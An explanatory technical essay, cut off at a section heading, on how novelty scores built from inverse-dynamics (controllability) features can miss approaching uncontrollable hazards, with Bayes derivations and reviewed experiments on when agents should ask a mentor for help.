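# Why novelty scores built on controllable features miss approaching hazards

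## Novelty scores, controllable features and asking for help

A novelty score is a machine's numerical estimate of how much its current situation differs from those it met in training. Engineers use these scores to steer a learning machine towards places it has not tried yet, and to decide when a machine at work should stop and ask a person for help. Both uses depend on which aspects of the situation the score includes. One well-known method is to train the machine to represent the aspects it can control. A score built this way can miss something that is about to hit the machine if the machine cannot control it.

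Suppose a small delivery robot learned to drive in a factory yard over thousands of runs, all on quiet days. It recorded its position, heading and wheel speed at each moment, and its novelty score uses only these numbers. One day a van comes round the corner and heads straight for the robot. The camera picks up the van, but the robot's position, heading and speed are all familiar, so the score stays low and the robot drives on without asking its operator for help. The score shoots up only at contact, the first moment at which the van changes what the robot's actions do, when the wheels slip and the position jumps. The lead time, meaning the time between the alarm and contact, is therefore zero.

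### Agents, features and scores

The robot is an agent, which in this field means any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. An action is a move it can make, such as forward, left or stop. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including the van. The agent usually has only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

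In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents on observations made of four grey-scale images, each 42 by 42 pixels, for a total of 7,056 numbers. Their encoder, a learned function that turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers called features, reduced these to 288. Later computations on the features can't recover information the encoder drops. If the yard with the van and the yard without it get the same features, which is called aliasing, any score computed from those features alone will be the same for both.

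The simplest formula is a distance-based score, the gap between the present features and the nearest stored ones:

score(o) = minᵢ ‖φ(o) − φ(oᵢ)‖

Here φ is the encoder, o is the current observation, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the stored observations. Robots already use variants of this score. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that measures the distance between current features and those from a set of successful runs, scaling each direction by its usual spread, and raises a warning when the running total passes a limit. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) fix one network with random weights, train a second network to copy its output on familiar data, and use the copying error as the novelty score. The error is small on familiar data and tends to be large elsewhere. They also use features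 from the robot's own policy, and they argue that unusual features predict failure better than unusual raw observations do.

### Epistemic uncertainty and the rule for asking

Designers intend a high novelty score to signal epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the literal meaning of "epistemic" as "relating to knowledge" and of "aleatoric" as "relating to chance". In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) explain that epistemic uncertainty comes from too little experience and shrinks as informative experience comes in, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain even after an infinite amount of experience. For example, uncertainty about whether a coin is fair is epistemic, while uncertainty about how a fair coin will land next is aleatoric.

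What an agent learns depends on which data it collects. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places and one hidden fact. Every observation at the first place is a coin flip unrelated to the fact, while a single observation at the second reveals it. An agent that trains only at the first place knows no more about the fact after a million observations than after none. Similarly, another thousand quiet days in the yard would teach the delivery robot nothing about vans, but an hour beside a road might teach it something.

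The agent acts alone unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case it hands the decision to a mentor, a person or trusted system. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the mentor selects the action for the agent. A threshold that is too low wastes the mentor's time, and one that is too high leaves the agent to act alone in dangerous situations, so designers usually set it from ordinary experience. Römer and colleagues calibrate theirs on a few successful runs to cap the false alarm rate. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns a robot policy that is still learning, sets the threshold for a novel state at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean of earlier scores. This flags roughly the most novel tenth of states if the scores follow a bell curve.

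Where mistakes do little harm, an agent hardly needs the rule, because it can try things, see what goes wrong and do better next time. Most of learning theory assumes that agents can learn this way, but some actions don't allow it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists the ones open to software agents: deleting a record, sending a message and committing a payment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build a theory for such cases. They treat the payoff of each step as the chance of getting through it without irreparable harm, and they multiply the chances together. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step therefore has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand steps.

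Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor could have avoided it for sure. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each independent of the right action in the others. If the sections far outnumber the questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. It guesses wrong a fixed share of the time, and the small losses compound. To avoid this result, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn. Their algorithm asks for help when a situation lies far from those it has already asked about. Under that assumption, both its extra risk over the mentor's and its rate of asking fall to zero as the run lengthens.

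Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, carry this over to agents that must also do a job well. Their agent settles on a tentative action, finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action, and asks again if the distance exceeds a threshold ε. What licenses it to act alone below ε is an assumption they call local generalization:

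|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

In this formula, s is the present situation, s′ is an earlier one, m(s) is the mentor's action in s, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. A wrong action taken below the threshold ε therefore lowers that chance by at most Lε.

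The situation s can be encoded in any way, but the theory doesn't cover the delivery robot's encoding. Let s be the yard with the van and s′ the same place without it. In features that hold only position, heading and speed, the distance between them is zero, so the inequality requires driving on to be exactly as safe as whatever the mentor would do about the van. No value of L makes that true. Plaut and colleagues make a similar point with X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot exceeds 3 mm, a good encoding has to place a 3.1 mm spot far from a 3 mm one. They also concede that their algorithm needs perfect distances, and that a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

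*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a poor encoding affects an agent's behaviour. The agent was trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right, then tested with the coin in random places. It had learned to run right, and would jump over the coin and carry on. When it could ask for help based on how unsure it was of its next move, it asked mostly when it reached the far wall and rarely at the coin. Using an anomaly score on the agent's own features worked better, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

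To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two deciders directly on the test levels, which no real designer could do. The decider that worked from the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. The decider that had only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The parallel with the van is loose, since a coin harms nobody and these features were shaped by reward rather than controllability. Still, the change was visible, and the request for help came after the mistake. No one has since found a generally reliable method. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control across 19 environments. No method was best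 in every environment, and all of them fell well short of the best possible performance.

### Why anyone would filter the features

Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly score on raw images, which leave nothing out. It barely beat the scores based on the agent's next move, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels among the scenery and the monsters.

Scenery that changes at random makes this much worse. Suppose static fills 40% of a 42-by-42 picture, about 706 pixels, each taking a random brightness between 0 and 1. The static alone contributes an average of about 118 to the squared distance between two frames, with a standard deviation of about 5. A van still some way off, covering twenty pixels and changing each by half the brightness range, adds 5. A threshold low enough to catch that van half the time would also make the robot call its operator on about one in six frames without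 a van.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem and have studied it mostly in exploration, where the agent is rewarded for novelty and so has an incentive to stay in front of the television. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely once parts of its world were random, and the copying-error score failed in the same way when it took the television's pixels as input. The damage can be smaller. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that a novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room as its rival,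 yet its success rate fell by about 11%, against 8% for the rival. Hou and colleagues still consider the problem open. None of these experiments involved a mentor, but an agent that decides when to ask for help compares the same kind of score with a threshold, so it will keep asking if static keeps that score high.

Filtering also reduces the number of times the agent asks for help. Plaut and colleagues prove an upper bound on these requests that includes a term growing like (D/ε)ⁿ, where D is the spread of situations the agent meets, ε is the novelty threshold, and n is the number of features describing each situation. If D is ten times ε, this term is a hundred for two features and ten billion for ten. An agent that had to become familiar with every combination of pixels would therefore need to ask for help far too often.

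### Three kinds of thing

Pathak and colleagues divided everything that can alter an agent's observations into three groups. The first is what the agent controls, such as its own position; these are controllable features. The second is what the agent cannot control but can be affected by, such as a vehicle driven by another agent. Things in this group that can do harm are uncontrollable hazards. The third is distractors, such as leaves moving in a breeze, which the agent cannot control and which do not affect it. The researchers wrote that good features should cover the first two groups and should not respond to distractors.

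Some features are only partly controllable. In the test worlds of *CIG* (2026), a noisy screen changes only when the agent takes a particular action, so the agent fully controls when the picture changes but not what appears. The television in Burda and colleagues' maze worked the same way, and it slowed down agents with controllability-trained features too.

Pathak and colleagues trained their encoder so that a second network could infer from its output which action the agent had just taken. A controllability-based novelty score is one computed on features of this kind. The researchers tested the filter in a three-dimensional maze from the game Doom, with white noise covering 40% of the image. Their agent reached a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did badly on a task it had managed without the noise. This is good evidence that the filter removes distractors, but the noise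 could not hurt the agent, so the test provides no evidence about whether hazards survive the filtering.

Burda and colleagues want features to be compact, stable and sufficient. Sufficient features contain all the important information. Pixels are sufficient but not compact. Features trained on controllability are compact, but Burda and colleagues rate their sufficiency only as "maybe", because these features could miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

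The van can affect the robot, but the robot's actions do not influence the van, and the original paper's two descriptions of its filter conflict on such cases. According to the abstract, the method ignores only aspects of the environment that cannot affect the agent, so the features would include the van. According to a later passage, training does not encourage the features to encode anything the agent's actions do not influence, so they would leave the van out. It is therefore unclear whether training on controllability puts uncontrollable hazards into the features or leaves the robot with a record of its own movements.

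## What inverse-dynamics training keeps and what it discards

Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module has three parts that train together: an encoder, an inverse-dynamics model that predicts which action the agent took, and a forward model that predicts the features one step later. Training pushes the encoder to include an oncoming van only if doing so reduces the error of one of the two models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working back from an outcome to its cause, shows when it does.

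### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module step by step

Each training transition consists of an observation oₜ, the action aₜ that followed it, and the next observation oₜ₊₁. The encoder φ passes each observation through four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, and outputs the 288 features.

The inverse-dynamics model g receives the features from before and after the action and gives each possible action a probability:

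âₜ = g(φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊₁))

The agent in the Doom maze had four actions: forward, left, right and doing nothing. With a short list like this, the inverse loss L_I is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the agent took. A model that gives the right action a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11, while one that gives all four actions equal probability has a loss of 1.39.

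The forward model f receives the present features and the action, and predicts the next features. Its loss is half the squared error:

L_F = ½ ‖f(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − φ(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Training minimises the weighted sum (1 − β) L_I + β L_F. Pathak and colleagues set β to 0.2, so the inverse loss counts four times as much as the forward loss. The curiosity reward is the forward error again, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

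rₜ = (η/2) ‖f(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − φ(oₜ₊₁)‖²

The agent therefore gets the most reward where its forward model predicts worst, which is often where it has little experience. This makes the reward a novelty score built on controllable features. A distance-based score on the same features depends just as much on what φ retains.

The module needs the inverse loss because, with the forward loss alone, the encoder can output the same features for every observation, and the forward model can then predict them perfectly without learning anything. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a model on the same pair of losses, without the curiosity reward. In a simulated block-pushing task, they could recover the pusher's position from the features almost perfectly when they trained with both losses (an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but the R² was only 0.43 with the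 forward loss alone.

The forward loss also pushes the encoder to discard whatever the forward model can't predict. Ivashkov and colleagues showed this with two dots on a white canvas, one moved by the agent and the other moving at random. The encoder had 64 features, but its output varied appreciably in only two directions, which matched the coordinates of the dot the agent controlled. Encoding the random dot's position would have raised the forward loss without helping the inverse model. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not control its rotation, which was random. A network trained to redraw the scene from the features drew a blob, the average of the triangle's orientations.

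A van is easier to predict than a random dot because it mostly keeps moving the same way, so the forward loss does little to remove it from the learned features. The loss does nothing to add the van either, because the squared error is the same whether a perfectly predictable feature is included or left out.

A different forward objective would reward including the van. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, study one they call forward information:

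J_fwd = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

Here Z and Z′ are the features before and after action A, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The term H(Z′ | Z, A) is the uncertainty left about the next features once the present features and the action are known, and a squared forward error measures roughly the same thing. The term H(Z′) grows as the features cover more of what varies in the world, so an encoder scores higher by including anything predictable. Rakelly and colleagues prove that features which maximise J_fwd are good enough for any task whose reward depends on the state. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module has a forward model but nothing corresponding to H(Z′), so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

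### The stated aim and the loss

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover things that can affect the agent, but neither loss has a term for such things. The inverse loss falls when the features make the agent's last action easier to guess, and the forward loss falls when the features are easier to predict. The features will therefore represent an approaching van only if doing so helps with guessing the action.

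A year later, Burda and colleagues, who include three of the original four researchers, doubted that such features sufficiently capture things the agent cannot "immediately" affect. The word "immediately" matters because the inverse model covers only a single step. The researchers raise the problem only as a potential downside, and most of their results are about how well curiosity works in games. Agents trained purely on curiosity with these features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games they tried.

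Good scores in video games with deadly hazards don't show that the curiosity features include those hazards. Pathak and colleagues report that their Super Mario agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so. But the agent's policy had its own convolutional layers and read the screen directly, so it could detect an enemy whether or not the curiosity features contained one. Curiosity reward also gave the agent a reason to dodge. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps getting killed sees only a small part of the game and runs out of curiosity reward there. Features that held only Mario's position would produce the same incentive. Missing hazards are a bigger problem for an agent that uses its novelty score to decide when to ask for help, because that score is computed from the features alone.

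### Why the hazard drops out

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, split the state s into three parts, which fit the delivery robot well:

- y is the controllable part, such as the robot's position.
- w is what the actions do not change but which can change how y moves, such as the van.
- e is everything else, such as leaves in the wind.

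Writing a prime for the value one step later, they assume that the parts develop as follows:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e)

The robot's next position depends on its present position, the van and the action. The van and the leaves each depend only on their own present state. We assume the camera shows the whole state.

Now let π(a | s) be the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the actions while the training data were collected. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was a, given the states before and after it, is

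P(a | s, s′) = π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, b)

where the sum runs over every action b that the agent could have taken. Put the three-part formula in place of p(s′ | s, a). The factors p(w′ | w) and p(e′ | e) then appear in the numerator and in every term of the sum. They have the same value each time, because neither depends on the action, so they cancel:

P(a | s, s′) = π(a | y, w, e) p(y′ | y, w, a) / Σ_b π(b | y, w, e) p(y′ | y, w, b)

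The van's next position w′ has vanished, which means that seeing where the van went is no help in guessing what the robot did. The van's present position w survives in two places: in the behaviour policy, and in the effect of the action on y. Suppose that the behaviour policy ignores both w and e, as it does when it picks actions at random. Suppose also that the van is still too far away to alter what the robot's actions do. Then w drops out of both places:

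P(a | s, s′) = π(a | y) p(y′ | y, a) / Σ_b π(b | y) p(y′ | y, b)

No inverse-dynamics model can do better than this probability, even with the full camera image, and a model given only y and y′ can match it.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between driving and stopping. Driving moves it one metre 90% of the time, and the rest of the time the wheels slip and it stays put. If the robot stayed put, the chance that it had chosen to stop is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. Suppose there is also a van that had a 70% chance of making the movement it just made, whichever action the robot chose. The top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by 0.7, giving 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.035), so the 0.7 cancels and the answer is still about 91%, whether the van is forty metres away or four.

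The last step concerns the encoder. Bastankhah and colleagues define minimal features for a related task, in which a model works out which of several learned skills an agent was using. Carried over to single actions, their definition says that a minimal encoder gives two states the same features exactly when swapping one for the other never changes P(a | s, s′), whether the swapped state comes before the action or after it. Two states that differ only in where the van is, or in where the leaves are, pass this test as long as the van is short of contact. So

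φ(y, w₁, e₁) = φ(y, w₂, e₂)

for all such van positions w₁ and w₂. The encoder aliases them, and any distance-based score computed on its features gives them the same value.

Earlier work had proved part of this. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) divide the state into only two parts. They define the "exogenous" part as information that the agent cannot control and that does not affect anything it can control, such as the ducks in a pond the agent walks past. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) use the same division and a similar application of Bayes' rule to show that the best possible guess of the action ignores the exogenous part. They also say that good features should include an obstacle that blocks a robot arm. Their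 result therefore covers distractors and is useful for filtering them out. The three-part version shows that a one-step inverse loss treats a hazard exactly like a distractor until contact.

This resolves the conflict between Pathak and colleagues' two descriptions of their filter. The later passage implies that the features leave out the van, which is correct until contact. The abstract implies that the features include it, which becomes correct only at contact or later.

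### When the hazard stays in after all

The derivation rests on several assumptions, and real systems break most of them at one time or another.

The inverse loss does not force the encoder to discard information it doesn't need. Lamb and colleagues point out that the encoder could copy its entire input, including the van, and the inverse model would do just as well. They therefore add a bottleneck, which limits how much information the features can carry. Rakelly and colleagues do the same in their experiments, tightening the limit only as far as they can without making the action predictions worse.

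The Intrinsic Curiosity Module has no explicit bottleneck. Its encoder starts from random weights, which already preserve much of the image. When Burda and colleagues froze an encoder at its random starting weights, their curious agents still outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of Atari games, close to the 75% for trained features. Some trace of a predictable van could therefore well survive training. But Bastankhah and colleagues found that features from their own related method left out noise without an explicit bottleneck, even in much larger networks, so an encoder without one can still discard some information.

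The features may also retain a trace of the hazard that is too faint for a distance-based score to detect. As Ivashkov and colleagues note, the encoder is free to stretch some directions in feature space and shrink others. Suppose that the features move by 1 for each metre the robot drives and by 0.01 for each metre the van drives. If the van drives forty metres, the features move by 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 they move when the robot rolls forward half a metre. The change caused by the van would therefore stay below a threshold set on ordinary driving.

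The behaviour policy can also lead the encoder to keep information about the van. If a human driver collected the training data and braked for vans, the actions depend on w, so the van's presence helps predict the action. Suppose the driver stops on 95% of steps when a van is near. If the robot stayed put with a van nearby, the probability that the action was "stop" is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1), or 99.5%, compared with 91% for the coin-tossing policy. The inverse model can therefore make better guesses if the encoder includes the van.

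Bastankhah and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence in a multi-step inverse model, which predicts the first action from observations several steps apart. They put an agent in a maze and added a random number that had no effect on anything in it. The data-collecting policy mixed moves towards a goal with moves driven by the number. The features largely ignored the number when the policy was 95% independent of it, but encoded it more at 60% independence and more still at 20%. So a reactive policy doesn't make the features encode hazards selectively. If a driver brakes for pigeons, for example, the features would encode pigeons too. Ivashkov and colleagues list the same problem among the limitations of their model.

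Even when the policy reacts to the hazard, inverse-dynamics training may not represent it. In the example, the van was a useful clue only because the wheels sometimes slipped, which left some doubt about what the robot had done. If the wheels never slipped, the robot's movement would always show whether the action was "stop" or "drive", and the van would add no information, however carefully the driver watched for it. This may explain a result that Rakelly and colleagues report from a game in which the agent catches falling fruit. They collected data with the best possible policy, which follows the fruit, but the inverse objective could still fail to represent the fruit, presumably because the paddle's movement already revealed the action.

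The Super Mario agent's features were trained on actions from the same policy that learned to dodge enemies, so those actions depended on the enemies. The actions were also hard to infer from the screen, because there were fourteen of them and jump height depended on how long the agent held a button. The features could therefore have encoded enemies as clues to the action, but the dodging doesn't prove that they did.

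The third assumption is that the hazard does not yet alter what the actions do, which by definition fails at contact. If the van is pressed against the robot so that driving never moves it, then staying put is no evidence of which action the robot took, and the probability that it was "stop" falls from 91% to 50%. Information about the van now helps the inverse model avoid an overconfident guess. If the training data include collisions, training therefore favours features that mark states in which the van is blocking the robot. It still does not favour features that distinguish a van at four metres from one at forty, because the robot's next action works as usual in both cases. A crosswind, by contrast, alters every movement of a drone from the moment it starts to blow. The inverse model needs information about the wind to work out whether the drone steered left or drifted left, so the features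 are likely to include it straight away. But the wind is already at contact by then, so including it provides no lead time.

Inverse-dynamics training can discard even a hazard that changes what actions do. On a patch of ice, for example, each "drive" command might carry the robot two metres instead of one. If the wheels otherwise work perfectly, movement still means "drive" and standing still means "stop", so the inverse model can identify the action without representing the ice. Training pushes the model to represent a hazard only if it makes the action harder to identify, which many dangerous things don't do.

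Finally, the formula describes only what occurred in training. The delivery robot trained on quiet days, so its data contained no vans, and training neither rewarded nor punished any particular way of encoding one. A van's unfamiliar pixels may produce odd features that make the score jump, or the score may stay flat. An engineer therefore has no grounds for relying on a jump.

### Controllable things can drop out too

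The inverse loss trains the features to identify the action, which doesn't require describing everything the agent controls. Efroni and colleagues warn that inverse-dynamics features can omit controllable as well as uncontrollable information.

Lamb and colleagues found an example with a real robot arm that moved among nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with walls between some of them. A television, flashing lights and toy birds served as distractions. The one-step inverse model discarded the distractions, but it also merged the left, centre and right positions of the middle row, because distinguishing them did not improve its predictions of the action. A second network identified the arm's true position from the features 87% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a multi-step method. A novelty score built on such features can therefore treat even an unfamiliar position of the agent's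 own body as familiar.

Some guarantees exist about what inverse-dynamics training keeps, but they are narrower than the word "controllable" suggests. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) proves one for linear systems, where effects add up. If a linear model can reconstruct a whole sequence of H actions exactly from the features at its start and end, and the training data contain enough variety of actions, the encoder must have kept every direction in which those actions can push the state. The theorem does not cover directions that no action can reach, such as the van's approach. Some recent designs use the inverse loss as more than a filter. *CF-JEPA* (2026), for instance, uses it to sort the features into controllable and uncontrollable parts.

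### Two meanings of "relevant"

Bastankhah and colleagues count an uncontrollable thing as relevant if it changes how the controllable part of the state moves. The van is relevant because it can knock the robot aside. A car that drives on at a red light moves exactly as it would at green, so in their scheme the colour of the light belongs to e, together with the leaves. The colour does change the reward, because driving on at red may bring a fine or a crash.

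Under this definition, a method that "preserves all control-relevant features" need not preserve traffic lights, though engineers could easily assume that it does. A controllability-based score may rise when the van eventually makes contact, which would at least give a late alarm. The colour of the light never changes what the car's controls do, so there is no such moment when the score would have to rise.

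Rakelly and colleagues call features sufficient if any two states with the same features also have the same long-run value for every action, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Stopping and driving on have very different values at a red light than at a green one, so sufficient features must distinguish the two colours. An objective is sufficient if every encoder that maximises it produces sufficient features.

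Rakelly and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that the inverse objective is not sufficient, meaning that an encoder can maximise it and still discard information the agent needs to choose the best action. In their counterexample, actions have fixed results, and the action that leads to a high reward is a₀ in state s₀ and a₁ in state s₁. An encoder that gives both states the same features still maximises the inverse objective, because the next state always reveals which action the agent took. But an agent that relies on these features can't tell s₀ from s₁, so it can't choose the right action in each. They calculated that the best policy it could learn has a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for an agent that sees the true states.

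The proposition shows that the simplest way of adding reward to the training, which is to have the features predict the immediate reward as well, does not fix this. In the example, s₀ and s₁ carry the same reward, and the difference appears only one step later, after the agent has acted. Features that merge the two states therefore predict the immediate reward perfectly. Similarly, nothing bad is happening yet to a car waiting at a junction, whatever the colour of the light. The delivery robot earns as much with a van twenty metres away as it does in an empty yard. Its reward drops only when the van hits it, so predicting the immediate reward requires the encoder to represent the collision but not the approach.

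Better data would not fix the objective either. Rakelly and colleagues assume that the data cover every state and that the models fit them perfectly, and they note that an objective that fails under these conditions also fails under realistic ones. Some encoders that maximise the inverse objective do have sufficient features, such as one that copies its whole input. The proposition shows that the objective permits an encoder to merge states that call for different actions, and the Bayes calculation shows when a minimal encoder must merge them.

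## The falling object: experiments on features the agent cannot move

The proof shows only that training can produce an encoder that loses something important, so experiments are needed to test whether trained encoders do lose it. Rakelly and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, in 2021, on a video game called *catcher*. The agent slides a paddle left or right to catch a piece of fruit that falls from the top of the screen. A catch earns a positive reward, a miss earns a negative one, and the episode then ends. The agent can't move the fruit but has to track it to play well. Later experiments vary things that *catcher* holds fixed, such as how predictable the uncontrollable object is and whether the agent needs to track it.

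### Catching fruit with frozen features

Rakelly and colleagues recorded 50,000 transitions while the paddle moved at random, enough to cover the game, including some accidental catches. They then trained several encoders on the recordings to turn each 64-by-64 picture into 256 features. They trained one with the inverse loss alone, using a bottleneck that brought it close to a minimal encoder, and another to maximise forward information. Finally, they froze each encoder and trained a new agent to play from its features.

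Agents using inverse features learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return than those using forward-information features. A decoder trained to read the fruit's position from the inverse features also made large errors. Rakelly and colleagues present these results as curves over five runs, which support a ranking of the methods better than they support any exact number. Forward-information features worked at least as well as learning directly from the picture and the reward, which shows that a network of this size could track the fruit and that the difference lay in the training objective.

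The result fits the Bayes calculation, since the paddle moved at random and the fruit did not affect its movement. In a variant of the game, the agent had to open a gripper to catch the fruit. An encoder trained to predict the next features without being given the action made the opposite error and left out the gripper, which the agent controlled completely.

Next, Rakelly and colleagues replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at random in every frame. The inverse features still failed to capture the fruit accurately, and the gap in return grew. The researchers suggest that an encoder may represent the circles instead of the fruit when its training objective doesn't require it to represent the fruit. If so, a novelty score built on those features would respond to the circles and miss the fruit. The inverse features also failed when the circles bounced smoothly around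 the screen.

In a further test, Rakelly and colleagues trained agents to copy the long-run value that an agent with the true positions had calculated for each action. The agents with inverse features again played badly, although their average error on these values was about the same as that of the agents with better features. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states changed the behaviour. An average over all frames can therefore hide errors that matter only in a few of them, such as those showing an approaching hazard.

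Missing the fruit reduces reward, but the fruit is not quite a hazard because it never pushes or blocks the paddle, and so makes no contact in the sense used here. *Catcher* tests whether features include an important uncontrollable object, but it can't show how a score behaves when such an object hits the agent.

### Separating control from relevance

The fruit is both uncontrollable and important, so *catcher* alone can't show how each property affects what an encoder keeps. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) varies the two separately. Its main test world is a 12-by-12-pixel image with a patterned background that shifts in a fixed way and a 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner that has two possible values. The patch either switches with the agent's action or changes by itself. The agent either earns a reward when its action matches the patch,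 or the patch has no bearing on reward. These options give four worlds, and the one with an uncontrollable, relevant patch corresponds to the falling fruit.

Another setting controls predictability. An uncontrollable patch keeps its value from one step to the next with probability p. At p = 1 it never changes, and at p = 0.5 each new value is a coin flip. The reward depends on the patch in the same way at every p, so any change in what the encoder retains must come from predictability. Pendharkar ran the main comparison at p = 0.5.

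The study trained one encoder design with six objectives. Reconstruction redraws the picture from the features. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the next features instead of the next pixels. Three more objectives use the agent's actions: a JEPA that receives the action, a controllability-based JEPA with an added inverse-dynamics model, and inverse dynamics trained on random actions. The last is a JEPA that also learns from reward labels. After training, the study tested how accurately a linear classifier could read the patch from the frozen features, with 0.50 as chance. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs. The inverse-dynamics row comes from a separate run of that objective, on data in which the agent mostly chose the rewarded action.

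| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, mostly rewarded actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

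The controllability-based objective and inverse dynamics on random actions both scored 0.52 on the relevant but uncontrollable patch, compared with 1.00 with reward labels. The encoders that lost the patch still produced features that varied in the equivalent of about 40 directions, so they had not failed altogether. The controllability-based objective also scored 0.52 in a second test world, a small grid with a drifting texture.

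This is weaker evidence about controllability than it appears, because the 0.67 for controllable patches averages one run that reached 1.00 and two that stayed near chance. In those two runs, the controllability-based encoder lost even the patch the agent controlled, so its 0.52 on the uncontrollable patch may reflect poor training rather than a working filter. Each world also contained only one patch. When that patch was uncontrollable, nothing in the 12-by-12 picture responded to the agent, so an inverse-dynamics model trained on random actions had nothing to learn. *Catcher* is a better test in this respect because the paddle and the fruit share the screen, so the encoder can keep one and drop the other.

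The behaviour policy made a large difference. When the data contained mostly rewarded actions, the inverse-dynamics features kept the uncontrollable patch perfectly if it was relevant and dropped it if it was not. Data from the best possible policy did not reliably have this effect in *catcher*, probably because the paddle's movement already revealed the action, whereas Pendharkar's patch was the only visible clue to it.

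With reward labels, the features kept both relevant patches and neither irrelevant one. Few labels were needed. Accuracy was 1.00 with 5% of transitions labelled and 0.77 with 2% (400 of the 20,000 training transitions), just above the 0.75 that Pendharkar counts as retention. But these labels were unusually informative, because the reward showed at once whether the action had matched the patch. In *catcher*, the reward arrives only when the fruit reaches the bottom, so the 2% figure does not show how many labels an encoder would need to learn about an approaching hazard.

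Enlarging the encoder from 16 to 1,024 features raised the plain JEPA's accuracy on the uncontrollable, relevant patch only from 0.51 to 0.56. The version with reward labels stayed at 1.00 up to 512 features and fell to 0.91 at 1,024, which Pendharkar attributes to too little training at that size. These results rule out lack of space as the reason the plain JEPA lost the patch. The comparison did not include the controllability-based version.

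Pendharkar also measured how far apart the two patch values lay in the features, which is close to what a distance-based score would use. The benchmark comes from bisimulation, a theory that treats two states as different when they lead to different rewards. In simplified form, with γ as the weight on the future,

d(s₁, s₂) = |r(s₁) − r(s₂)| + γ × (distance between what follows s₁ and what follows s₂)

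When the patch is a coin flip, both states have the same prospects, so the second term is zero. The rewards differ by 1, so the distance is 1, and features that follow the theory must keep the states apart. In the plain JEPA's features, the centres of the two groups were only 0.105 apart after adjusting for their spread. With reconstruction they were 1.998 apart, and training on the correct patch values gave the same figure. These distances use a different scale from the theoretical 1, so they are best compared with each other. The comparison comes from a single run and leaves out the controllability-based version, but it shows that a distance-based score can barely change in response to something that decides the reward.

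### Dots that move on their own

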